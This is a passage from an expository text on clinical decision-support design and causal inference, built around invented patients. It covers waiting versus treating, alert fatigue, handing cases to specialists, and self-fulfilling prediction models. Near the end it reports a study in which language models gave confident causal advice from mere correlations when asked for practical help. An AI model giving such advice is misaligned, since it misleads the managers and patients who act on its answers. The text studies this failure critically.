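The main practical advantage Yin and colleagues claim is that users can contest the result. A doctor who disagrees with a ranking can add an argument, remove a link or change a weight, and see how this affects the ranking. The graph also faithfully explains the ranking, because the system calculates the ranking from it, but the graph can still contain medical errors. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that building an accurate graph is difficult and that users could add poor or misleading evidence. They present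 no experiment with users.

A ranking also has part of the problem Miller wanted to avoid, because a doctor could fixate on the top option just as she might on a recommendation. Yin and colleagues regard the ranking as the system's preferences, not a final decision, but it still puts one option first unless there is a tie.

Unlike the five designs in Miller's comparison, the graph lets users express their values. In Anna's case, "the treatment can cause serious harm" could be an argument attacking "treat", and she could raise its weight if she particularly feared that harm. But Yin and colleagues allow an initial weight to stand for either an argument's importance or confidence that it is true. Anna might enter the same low weight whether she thought the harm unlikely or thought it likely but easy to live with, and her doctor couldn't tell from the number which she meant.

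## When should the user act, and when should the system speak?

Anna's doctor has to decide when to treat her, and the designers of the doctor's software have to decide when it should show the doctor advice. Both have to weigh the benefits of waiting or interrupting against the drawbacks.

### Act now or wait

Anna's figures so far have been averages. Suppose they cover two kinds of patient. In half of the patients like her, treatment lowers the risk of the complication from 20% to 4%. In the other half it does nothing, so the average risk with treatment is still 12%. Everyone treated runs the 5% risk of harm from the treatment. Nobody knows yet which kind Anna is, but a test will show it after a delay.

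Treating everyone now lowers the total risk from 20% to 17%, a gain of 3 points. A doctor who waits for the test can treat only the patients who respond. Each of them gains 16 points and loses 5, but some of the benefit may disappear during the delay. If k is the share that survives:

Gain from waiting = 0.5 × (16k − 5)

This is more than 3 when k is above 11/16, or about 0.69.

| Choice | Total risk |
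|---|---|
| No treatment | 20% |
| Treat now | 17% |
| Wait, with all the benefit intact (k = 1) | 14.5% |
| Wait, with 80% of it left | 16.1% |
| Wait, with half of it left | 18.5% |

Waiting for the test result spares patients who don't respond to the treatment a pointless 5% risk, a gain of 2.5 points on average. The others lose part of their benefit, or 8 × (1 − k) points on average, where k is the fraction of the benefit that remains after the wait. If the benefit shrinks each week by 5% of its original size, the gain and loss are equal after a little over six weeks, so a doctor should wait for a result expected in four weeks but treat now if it will take eight. A less reliable test shortens the time worth waiting. If it misclassifies one in ten responders and one in ten non-responders, waiting is better only when k is above about 0.76.

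The best choice also depends on Anna's values. If she counts the treatment's harm double, that rules out treating her now. But waiting for the test and treating her only if she is likely to respond is still better than doing nothing, provided k is above about 0.63. A system that offered only "treat" and "don't treat" would then leave out her best option.

Advising a doctor to wait is therefore incomplete without explaining what waiting would reveal, what its downsides would be, and the date after which it would no longer be worthwhile.

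### A learned rule for starting a drug

Intensive care doctors face a similar choice in septic shock, in which an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure. They first give norepinephrine, which narrows the blood vessels, and may then add a second drug, vasopressin. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, current guidelines recommend adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, but the best time to add it remains uncertain.

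Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, looked for a better rule with reinforcement learning, a method that finds the sequence of actions with the highest total reward. They divided the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals into hours, and for each hour the program chose whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance in the blood that tends to rise in severe shock. The researchers set the weight of each part in advance, so the rule contains value judgements as well as predictions. They also discounted rewards by 1% an hour, so an outcome five days away counts about 30% as much as an immediate one.

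The researchers then compared the rule with what doctors had done for 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock to start | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at start (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The median times differ by only an hour, but the share of patients treated nearly triples. The rule was meant to determine when to give the drug, but its recommendations differed from doctors' decisions mostly on whether to give it at all.

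Patients whose treatment matched the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). But nobody had used the rule to treat them, and Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use would first need randomised trials. Records of past care can't fully separate a drug's effect from doctors' reasons for giving it. The researchers estimate that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it raised both the chance of matching the rule and the risk of death by more than 45%. The association with mortality also lost statistical significance when they gave every part of the reward equal weight, or when they used two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks, which is a serious weakness in a rule about timing.

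*ABC’S of AI*, a guide to help clinicians interpret AI studies, gives another reason for doubt by comparing the result with earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. Together, those trials gave a best estimate of a 5% reduction in the risk of death, with a range that included no benefit. The guide therefore advises caution about the larger effect.

HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports on a randomised trial that has since tested earlier treatment directly. The trial compared two hospital-wide strategies in 3,959 patients. One recommended vasopressin once the dose of similar drugs reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the other recommended it at 0.4. After 28 days, 31.8% of patients under the early strategy and 33.0% under the late one had died. The researchers did not regard this difference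 as a reduction in mortality.

Doctors sometimes departed from both strategies. Among the patients whose care was most likely to differ, 68.0% received vasopressin under the early strategy and 42.7% under the late one. The trial therefore compared two policies, and giving the drug early to every patient might have had a different effect. The trial also used a single dose threshold, whereas the learned rule accounted for lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began. The rule could still identify some patients who benefit from an early start, but the trial removes much of the support for a general instruction to start sooner.

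Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded in Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient's shock gets worse. In the terms of Anna's case, k seems to have been close to 1. Waiting did little harm, and it showed which patients could do without an expensive infusion.

### When an interruption is worth its cost

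A system with useful advice can still give it at a bad moment. If an interruption costs the user C whether or not it helps, and brings a benefit B when it does, then it pays on average only when:

Probability that it helps × B > C

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a more general version of this rule for software that shares a task with its user. Its example is LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

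Suppose an appointment filled in correctly saves the user 60 seconds, an unwanted one takes 30 seconds to clear away, and a question takes 10 seconds to answer. The average gains, where p is the probability that she wants the appointment, are:

- doing nothing: 0
- asking: 60p − 10
- acting: 60p − 30 × (1 − p)

The program should do nothing when p is below 1/6 (about 17%), ask when p is between 1/6 and 2/3, and act when p is above 2/3.

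The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. If she is concentrating on something else and a question makes her lose 40 seconds of work, asking is better than staying silent only when p is above 67%. If she is in a hurry and missing an appointment would have serious consequences, B rises and the threshold falls. Horvitz let users set these values or choose the thresholds directly.

He also studied how long a system should wait before offering help. People spent longer on longer messages before opening the calendar, though the increase levelled off for the longest ones. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading. The paper describes the reasoning and design but has no experiment showing that people worked better with them.

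The same reasoning applies to an assistant built on a language model, which can answer an unclear request at once or ask for more information first. Like waiting for Anna's test, asking has value only if the result could change the choice. Suppose someone asks whether to repay a mortgage early, and the assistant's usual advice is right for 80% of people but would cost each of the other 20% a £500 penalty. A question that identifies those people is worth £100 on average, far more than the few seconds it takes to answer. A question about the borrower's age is worth nothing if no answer would change the advice.

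### Alert fatigue

Interrupting users can make them more likely to ignore later interruptions. People who receive many unhelpful warnings tend to dismiss warnings without reading them, including the important ones. This is called alert fatigue.

A program can detect most cases of sepsis, the body's damaging response to an infection, even though most of its alerts are false. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop sepsis. The program raises an alert for 40 of them and for 190 of the 950 patients without sepsis. It detects 80% of cases, but only 40 of its 230 alerts, about one in six, are correct. If each alert takes three minutes to check, staff spend eleven and a half hours checking them all.

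Even a correct alert may give the doctor no new information. If staff had already recognised sepsis in 30 of the 40 patients, only ten alerts, or one in 23, could change anyone's care. A developer who reports only the share of cases detected leaves this out, because that figure doesn't show whether the alerts came before the doctor's own diagnosis.

A less sensitive program can therefore lead staff to notice more cases. Suppose the hospital raises the threshold, so that the program finds 30 cases of sepsis instead of 40 but produces only 57 false alarms. About a third of its alerts are now correct. If staff read half of the alerts under the old setting and 90% under the new one, they read 20 correct alerts before the change and 27 after it. The result depends on how many more of the alerts staff read, so a hospital would have to measure their response as well as the program's accuracy.

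Hospitals also have to choose between interrupting the doctor with a warning and putting it somewhere she will look anyway. A note in the patient's record takes less of her attention than a message that blocks the screen. A note suits a risk that can wait until the next ward round, but not one that needs treatment within the hour.

### Handing cases over

Some systems are meant to decide routine cases without a person. In learning to defer, a system answers some cases and hands the rest to someone else. The simplest version hands over every case in which the system's confidence is low. This ignores how well the person would do. If the system has a 60% chance of being right and the specialist has a 55% chance, handing over makes an error more likely. If the system has an 85% chance and the specialist a 99% chance, the case should go to the specialist, although the system is fairly confident.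 A better rule is to hand over when:

P(person is right) − P(system is right) > cost of the person's time ÷ cost of an error

If an error costs 50 times as much as the specialist's time on a case, she should take every case where she is more than two percentage points more likely than the system to be right.

The gain can be large when the system and the specialist are good at different things. Suppose 70 of every 100 cases are routine, and the system gets 95% of these right while the specialist gets 90%. On the 30 unusual cases, the system gets 60% right and the specialist 80%.

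| Who decides | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| System alone | 84.5 |
| Specialist alone | 87 |
| System on routine cases, specialist on unusual ones | 90.5 |

This is complementarity, and the specialist sees fewer than a third of the cases.

To learn a rule for handing cases to a specialist, developers need past cases with both the correct answer and the specialist's own answer. They can then train the predictions and the handover rule together, so that the system improves most on the cases it will keep. But the rule is fitted to the specialists in those records, so if a less experienced colleague takes over, some cases will be wrongly divided between the system and that colleague. The rule also determines how the people being judged are treated. In lending, for example, the system decides ordinary applications and a person decides unusual ones. An applicant who wants to contest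 a refusal would need to know whether the system or a person made it.

### Who answers first

When a person and a system work on the same case, designers have to decide whether the person sees the system's answer before forming her own. If she sees it first, she may anchor on it and adjust too little. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", features meant to prevent this by pushing people to think at the moment of decision.

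The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others saw the suggestion only after clicking for it, making their own decision, or waiting 30 seconds. Another condition had no AI.

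The table gives the results for picking the ingredient to remove.

| Measure | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did far better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Forcing also didn't significantly improve accuracy across all the meals. The averages imply that participants were right about 72% of the time when a correct suggestion appeared at once and about 67% of the time with forcing, so a small loss on the many correct suggestions nearly cancelled the gain on the few wrong ones. If those rates held, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one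 another, so the experiment can't show whether having people decide first works better than making them wait for the suggestion or click to see it.

Participants' dislike of the forcing designs is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. They rated these designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also gave them lower average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system, but neither difference was statistically significant. The evidence for a trade-off is mainly a correlation. Participants who trusted or liked their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

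Buçinca and colleagues also compared participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, high scorers got the whole task right 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% without it. Low scorers improved from 3% to 6%, which could easily be chance. Both groups got better at picking out the ingredient to remove.

Experts at their usual work might behave differently. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the results, and could then revise it.

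Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start agreed with them slightly more often than those who answered first (91% of findings compared with 89%). The difference was clearer for findings the AI marked as present, of which the first group reported 71% and the second 65%. On findings where the correct answer was most certain, radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start were more accurate when the AI was right (96% compared with 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% compared with 66%).

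The display itself affected which findings radiologists reported. The AI gave every finding a confidence score, and the screen marked those at 60% or above with a red triangle. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output first, the share of findings they reported rose from 20% just below that threshold to 48% just above it. In the other group, it rose from 25% to 40%. The triangle probably worked as a recommendation, since confidence barely differed between findings on either side of the threshold. Seeing the AI's output first had only a small effect for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because radiologists examined these more carefully.

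Overall accuracy was 91% for the group that saw the AI first and 90% for the other, compared with 94% for the AI alone. These figures are not very informative because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so someone who marked every finding as absent would have scored 93%. The rates of missed findings were also close, at 16% and 17%. The study had too few participants to detect a modest difference in performance.

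Answering before consulting the AI took no longer, averaging about 190 seconds per image in both groups. But the radiologists who did so then changed only 70 of 10,560 assessments, and only about 5% of those in which they had disagreed with the AI. They also found the AI less useful. A first answer can become an anchor too, and in this study it led radiologists to make very little use of a more accurate system.

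A hospital might still want that first answer as an independent check, as the Norwegian hospital did when its clinicians assessed infants before seeing a risk score. It would then need to make sure disagreements with the AI are taken seriously, perhaps by sending them to a second radiologist, at least when the finding is urgent and the system has a good record on it. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who had answered first were less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, so letting them decide when to ask for one may not be enough.

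## What would happen if the user acted differently?

Anna's doctor has another patient, Ben, who is also invented. Without treatment, Ben has a 40% chance of the complication that threatens Anna. Treatment would lower that only to 39%, and it carries the same 5% risk of harm, so his total risk is 44% with treatment and 40% without. If the two harms are equally bad, the doctor should not treat him.

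A program that ranks patients by risk puts Ben ahead of Anna because his risk is 40% and hers is 20%. A doctor who can treat only one of them and follows the ranking will treat Ben, even though treatment adds four serious events per 100 patients like him and prevents three per 100 patients like Anna. Both risk predictions are correct, but neither shows how much treatment would change the outcome.

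Ranking people by risk sometimes identifies who would gain most from treatment. If treatment removed 40% of everyone's risk, as it does for Anna, Ben's risk of the complication would fall from 40% to 24%, and he would gain more than she would. But a risk score doesn't measure the effect of treatment, so it can't show whether treatment works equally well for everyone.

### Two possible outcomes, one of them unseen

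Statisticians describe the problem with potential outcomes. Each patient has one outcome if the doctor treats her, written Y¹, and one if the doctor does not, written Y⁰. Here Y is 1 if the complication occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The conditional treatment effect is the average difference between the two among patients with the same characteristics x:

Conditional treatment effect = E[Y¹ | x] − E[Y⁰ | x]

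Treatment lowers the risk of the complication by 8 percentage points for patients like Anna and by 1 point for patients like Ben. Once the treatment's own harm is included, it lowers total risk by 3 points for patients like Anna and raises it by 4 points for patients like Ben. In a trial with equal numbers of both, treatment would appear to raise total risk by an average of half a point, which would hide the benefit to patients like Anna.

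*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving doctors and patients both the risk with treatment and the risk without it, because the two together are more informative than the difference between them. For example, a patient whose risk without treatment is very low may not want treatment, however well it works.

Nobody ever sees both outcomes for the same patient. If the doctor treats Anna, her outcome without treatment, Y⁰, remains unknown, and researchers have to estimate it from other people.

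### Seeing, intervening and looking back

The computer scientist Judea Pearl separates three levels of causal question. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gives the notation in the table; the examples apply it to Anna.

| Level | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | P(y \| x) | How often do patients who received the treatment have the complication? |
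| Intervening | P(y \| do(x)) | How often would it occur if doctors treated every patient like Anna? |
| Looking back | P(y_x \| x′, y′) | Anna had the treatment and stayed well. Would she have had the complication without it? |

According to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which *RAudit* (2026) summarises, researchers can't use data from one level to answer questions at the next without adding assumptions.

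Predicting what a treatment will do is different from judging afterwards whether it helped, and the difference is easy to overlook. Suppose a huge randomised trial confirms that Anna's risk of the complication is 20% without treatment and 12% with it. Of every 100 treated patients, 88 avoid the complication. If treatment never causes it, eight of those 88 owe this to the treatment. But the totals would be the same if treatment protected all 20 patients who would otherwise have had the complication and caused it in 12 others. If Anna is treated and avoids the complication, the chance that treatment prevented it is therefore between 8/88 and 20/88, or 9% and 23%, and a larger trial would not narrow that range.

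A causal model can produce a single answer in three steps, which *Bridging the gap between hepatocellular carcinoma management guidelines and personalised medicine* applies to liver cancer. The researcher infers the patient's unobserved characteristics from what happened to her (abduction), changes the treatment in the model (action), and calculates the new outcome (prediction). However, *CAFE* (2026) shows that different causal structures can fit the same records equally well and still give different answers about what would have happened to one person, so its method combines the answers from many plausible structures.

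Anna's doctor is choosing what to do next, so she only needs to know what would happen if she intervened. A hospital reviewing a past death needs to know what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

### Estimating an effect from records

Randomised trials answer that question most directly because chance decides who gets the treatment. Ordinary records can mislead, as the following invented figures for 1,000 patients like Anna show. Doctors treated most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

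| | Treated | Complications | Untreated | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 6 (6%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Severe | 400 | 72 (18%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All | 500 | 78 (15.6%) | 500 | 70 (14%) |

Treatment cuts the risk by 40% in both groups, but treated patients had more complications overall. Severity is a confounder because it affected both the doctors' choices and the outcomes.

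A researcher who has severity on record can correct for it by weighting each patient by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment she received. Doctors treated 20% of mild cases, so each treated mild patient counts five times. They treated 80% of severe cases, so each treated severe patient counts 1.25 times. The weighted complications are 6 × 5 + 72 × 1.25 = 120 per 1,000, or 12%. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 20%, and both results match Anna's original figures.

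Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, set out three conditions for such estimates.

- **No unmeasured confounding.** The records must contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors judged severity by looking at the patient and wrote nothing down, nobody could calculate the weights.
- **Both actions taken among similar people.** If doctors had treated every severe case, the records would contain no untreated severe patients to learn from. Software may still produce a number by extending the pattern from mild cases.
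- **Well-defined actions.** "Treated" must mean the same thing in the records as it will for the new patient. It may cover several doses, or treatment on the first day and treatment a month later. The condition also fails when treating one person affects another, as vaccination does.

PREDICT, a real risk calculator, shows what happens when the first condition isn't met. It estimates the five-year risk of heart disease and stroke from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, and one of its inputs is whether the person takes blood pressure medication. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes this medication, and got a risk of 15%. When they changed only the medication to "no", the estimate fell to 11%. Stopping her tablets would not make her safer. The estimate fell because people who take them often have a history of high blood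 pressure, which the model leaves out.

Adding more variables doesn't always help. A British study of deaths from COVID-19 included respiratory disease among its model's inputs, and smoking then appeared protective. Smoking causes respiratory disease, so including it removed part of smoking's harm from the estimate. The model's developers warned against interpreting the result as causal, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

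Training a model only on people who had the treatment doesn't help either. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs or heart. All 58 used data only from patients already on the machine, although 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it.

### The asthma patients

The best-known example comes from a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one program learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia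 patients. Using the rule to send them home would have removed the care that lowered their risk.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which are hard for people to interpret. The researchers assumed that these networks had learned the same pattern, and worried that they might have learned other patterns the researchers couldn't see, such as a similar one for pregnant women. So they chose a simpler, less accurate model for use with patients.

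Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. It again linked asthma to lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. An expert can delete such a term or change it so that asthma raises the risk. That removes a dangerous rule but doesn't show what would happen to asthma patients at home, because few of those in the records had gone home. Experts reading the model can also most easily spot patterns that contradict medical knowledge, so a misleading pattern that looks plausible could pass unnoticed.

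The model predicted risk under current care, meaning the care that similar patients in the records had received. Van Geloven and colleagues raise the same concern about QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Some people in its data started statins later, so a low score may partly reflect treatment that the new patient has not yet received.

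### Predictions that make themselves true

Once doctors act on a model, their decisions change the outcomes it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model can harm patients and still look accurate. In the paper's example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and stops treating patients with a poor predicted outlook, who have fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit.

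Some invented survival rates, with equal numbers of each tumour, show the effect on the model's apparent accuracy.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, everyone treated | 60% survive | 40% survive | 0.60 |
| After, only slow-growing treated | 60% survive | 25% survive | 0.68 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. It rises because the patients the model rated as worse off now do even worse. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model had improved, even though 15 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours died within six months.

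Checking calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, would reveal a change here, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which 25% survive. But it can't show whether a change is good or bad. If a program correctly puts the risk of the complication at 20% for patients like Anna and doctors respond by treating them, only 12% will have it, and the program's prediction will look too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed outcomes, because it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment has no effect.

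Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple case with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They do not show how often such harm occurs in practice. They recommend giving the model to randomly selected doctors or other caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

Self-fulfilling predictions also prevent anyone from collecting the evidence that could correct them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to deny ECMO to people who have had stem-cell transplants, because few of them survive. If ECMO machines later improved enough to save these patients, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would be receiving the treatment.

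### Many decisions in a row

Treatment in intensive care involves a series of choices, and a policy is a rule for making each one. Off-policy evaluation uses records of what doctors did to estimate what would have happened under a different policy. A common method, importance sampling, has four steps:

1. Estimate how likely doctors were to choose each action for a patient in a given state.
2. At each decision, divide the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action by the probability that doctors would.
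3. Multiply these ratios over the patient's whole stay to get her weight.
4. Average the patients' outcomes using the weights.

Weight = product over all decisions of [P(action under the new policy) ÷ P(action under the doctors' policy)]

This extends the weighting used for Anna's records from one decision to many. If the new policy always picks a single dose, a patient's weight falls to zero the first time her doctor picked a different one. After a long series of decisions, few patients may still have a nonzero weight. The table assumes 17,083 patients and 12 decisions each.

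| Chance that the doctor's choice matches the policy at each decision | Patients who match throughout |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 4,800 |
| 70% | about 240 |
| 50% | about 4 |

In the last row, one more death raises the estimated death rate by about 25 percentage points. Errors in the probabilities estimated in the first step also multiply. If a researcher estimates each probability as 45% when it is really 50%, the final weights are 3.5 times too large. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights, cancels an error that is the same for every patient, but not one that differs between patients. A researcher could keep more patients by letting the policy sometimes choose other doses, but that would evaluate a different policy from the one proposed.

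The figure of 17,083 comes from the AI Clinician, a program developed at Imperial College London and published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. *Artificial intelligence in health care* calls it a proof of concept and notes that the right balance between the two treatments is still debated. The developers used records from Boston intensive care units from 2001 to 2012, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks, sorted patients into 750 states, and had the program suggest doses for each block.

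This design makes all three conditions hard to meet. Two patients in the same state may look very different at the bedside, and a doctor who gives more of a drug to the sicker patient creates confounding. Some doses may be rare or absent in some states. A four-hour total doesn't show whether the fluid came before or after the vasopressor.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of clinicians using a model of this type, cites an estimate that such systems could cut mortality from about 13% to about 5%. It also calls the effect of treatment on individual sepsis patients "largely unknowable". An eight-percentage-point fall in mortality would be remarkable. By comparison, the 2026 randomised trial of starting vasopressin earlier, a much simpler change in sicker patients, found no reduction in deaths.

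Critics of this research focus on evaluation. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) wrote that learned sepsis policies "still face a severe evaluation challenge", both in scoring treatments during learning and in judging the finished policy. They proposed a scoring system that includes indicators from treatment guidelines as well as mortality, and a new method of off-policy evaluation. A better method can use the available patient data more efficiently, but researchers can't use it to learn what happens after doses that doctors never gave.

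The AI Clinician's developers published more details of their methods in 2019, and other groups built similar programs. Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis*, trained one on records from 14 hospitals in Pennsylvania and used weighted importance sampling to compare it with doctors. The learned vasopressin rule of 2025 also relied on records of past care. In 2023, researchers tested the AI Clinician's suggestions on doctors using 24 patient scenarios. This measured the effect on prescriptions, which is useful to know before a trial, but not whether patients would do better.

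### Testing predictions under each alternative

Ordinary validation compares a model's predictions with what happened. If a model predicts outcomes under several actions, this tests only its predictions for the action each patient received, and it can favour the wrong model. Van Egeraat, Keogh and van Geloven demonstrate this in *ipeval*, a software package, with simulated patients for whom treatment is beneficial. They compare a model that ignores a confounder with one that corrects for it by weighting.

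| Test | Measure | Model that ignores the confounder | Model that corrects for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.197 | 0.208 |
| If nobody had treatment | Brier score | 0.208 | 0.194 |
| | Observed ÷ predicted cases | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| If everyone had treatment | Brier score | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| | Observed ÷ predicted cases | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The first model performs better on the ordinary test, although its predictions would favor treating no one. It predicts too few bad outcomes without treatment and too many with it. The package detects this by reweighting the test patients, using a method from *Prediction under hypothetical interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023). The simulation had only one confounder, which was known and recorded. With real patients, an unrecorded confounder could distort both the model and the test.

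*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) therefore separates checking whether the assumed treatment effects are correct from checking whether the predicted risks are accurate if those effects are correct. Because the first check is harder, the paper suggests repeating the validation with effects 10% or 20% larger and smaller. In Anna's case, if the treatment's benefit were 20% smaller than estimated, her total risk with treatment would be 18.6%, still below 20%. The advice would change only if the benefit were more than 37.5% smaller.

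Trials can help with both checks. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* combines a randomised trial with records from the population in which doctors will use the model, because trial participants often differ from ordinary patients. *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (2025) tests predicted benefits in groups. Nobody can observe Anna's benefit, but a trial can show whether patients with a predicted benefit of eight points gain eight points on average.

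Agreement with doctors is a poor substitute for these tests. *Beyond static risk scores*, a 2026 study of a program that simulates possible patient outcomes before surgery, reports that the program's suggestions matched 76.2% of doctors' decisions among patients who did well. Those patients might have done just as well with different care, and the paper states that this match rate does not estimate benefit.

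### Asking a language model

People also ask language models what-if questions, though these models learned from text and may have no relevant patient data. *METER* (2026) tested models on three kinds of causal question about short texts. Gemini 3 Pro came close to human accuracy at identifying causes but was further below it on the other two.

| Question | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| What caused what | 93.5% | 95.8% |
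| What an intervention would do | 81.9% | 92.8% |
| What would have happened otherwise | 73.1% | 91.0% |

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) offers an explanation based on training text, which mostly reports what happened and so gives a model few examples of what would have happened if something had been different.

Open questions are harder to score because they have no single right answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 of them, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62%. Half of the score measures whether the answer's text supports each causal step it contains, and the other half measures whether it covers the points on a checklist, so 64.62% isn't the percentage of answers that were correct. GPT-5.4 did the scoring and may have favoured a model from the same company.

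A model may recognise that evidence is weak and still give confident advice. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models statistics about companies' use of AI that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models withheld a causal judgement in at least 91.7% of trials when the prompt asked for an academic assessment, but in at most 18.3% when it asked for practical advice. A follow-up asking the model to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored the caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

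The follow-up more or less points the model to the problem, so it doesn't show that the model would find it unaided. The study is also a working paper with only six scenarios, all on one subject. Still, managers who ask what to do about a correlation are the people most likely to act on it, and these models rarely warned them.

As in the *ipeval* simulation, a model can match observed outcomes well and still be wrong about what an action would do. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) had language models simulate participants in social science experiments. Simulations that matched individual people's answers about equally well differed in how accurately they estimated a treatment's effect. Choosing the prompts that best matched individuals' answers made the effect estimates worse more often than better.

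### Showing the alternatives

An honest display would give an estimate for each option, with its uncertainty, and say where there are too few data for an estimate. Anna's might look like this, with invented ranges:

| Option | Complication | Harm from treatment | Total | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 20% (17–23%) | None | 20% (17–23%) | Randomised trial |
| Treat now | 12% (9–15%) | 5% (3–8%) | 17% (13–21%) | Randomised trial |
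| Treat in four weeks | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Only 11 similar patients waited |

The difference between the two options needs its own range. If the estimates are independent, treating Anna now could be anywhere from about eight percentage points better than no treatment to two points worse. The separate columns also let her weigh the two harms differently, which she couldn't do with only the total.

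The evidence column matters because the ranges usually cover only the chance variation from having a limited number of patients. If the figures had come from hospital records, an unrecorded confounder could put the true value well outside the ranges, and adding more records would narrow them without removing that error. The display should also state what "no treatment" means. For Anna, it must mean that she never receives the treatment, whereas a risk under current care would include patients who started it later.

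For an asthma patient in the pneumonia project, the row for treatment at home should have been almost empty. A doctor who saw that would have had a reason to keep the patient in hospital. But an empty row may look like a fault in the software, and developers may be tempted to fill it with the model's best guess.

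## What would have to change for the system to give a different answer?

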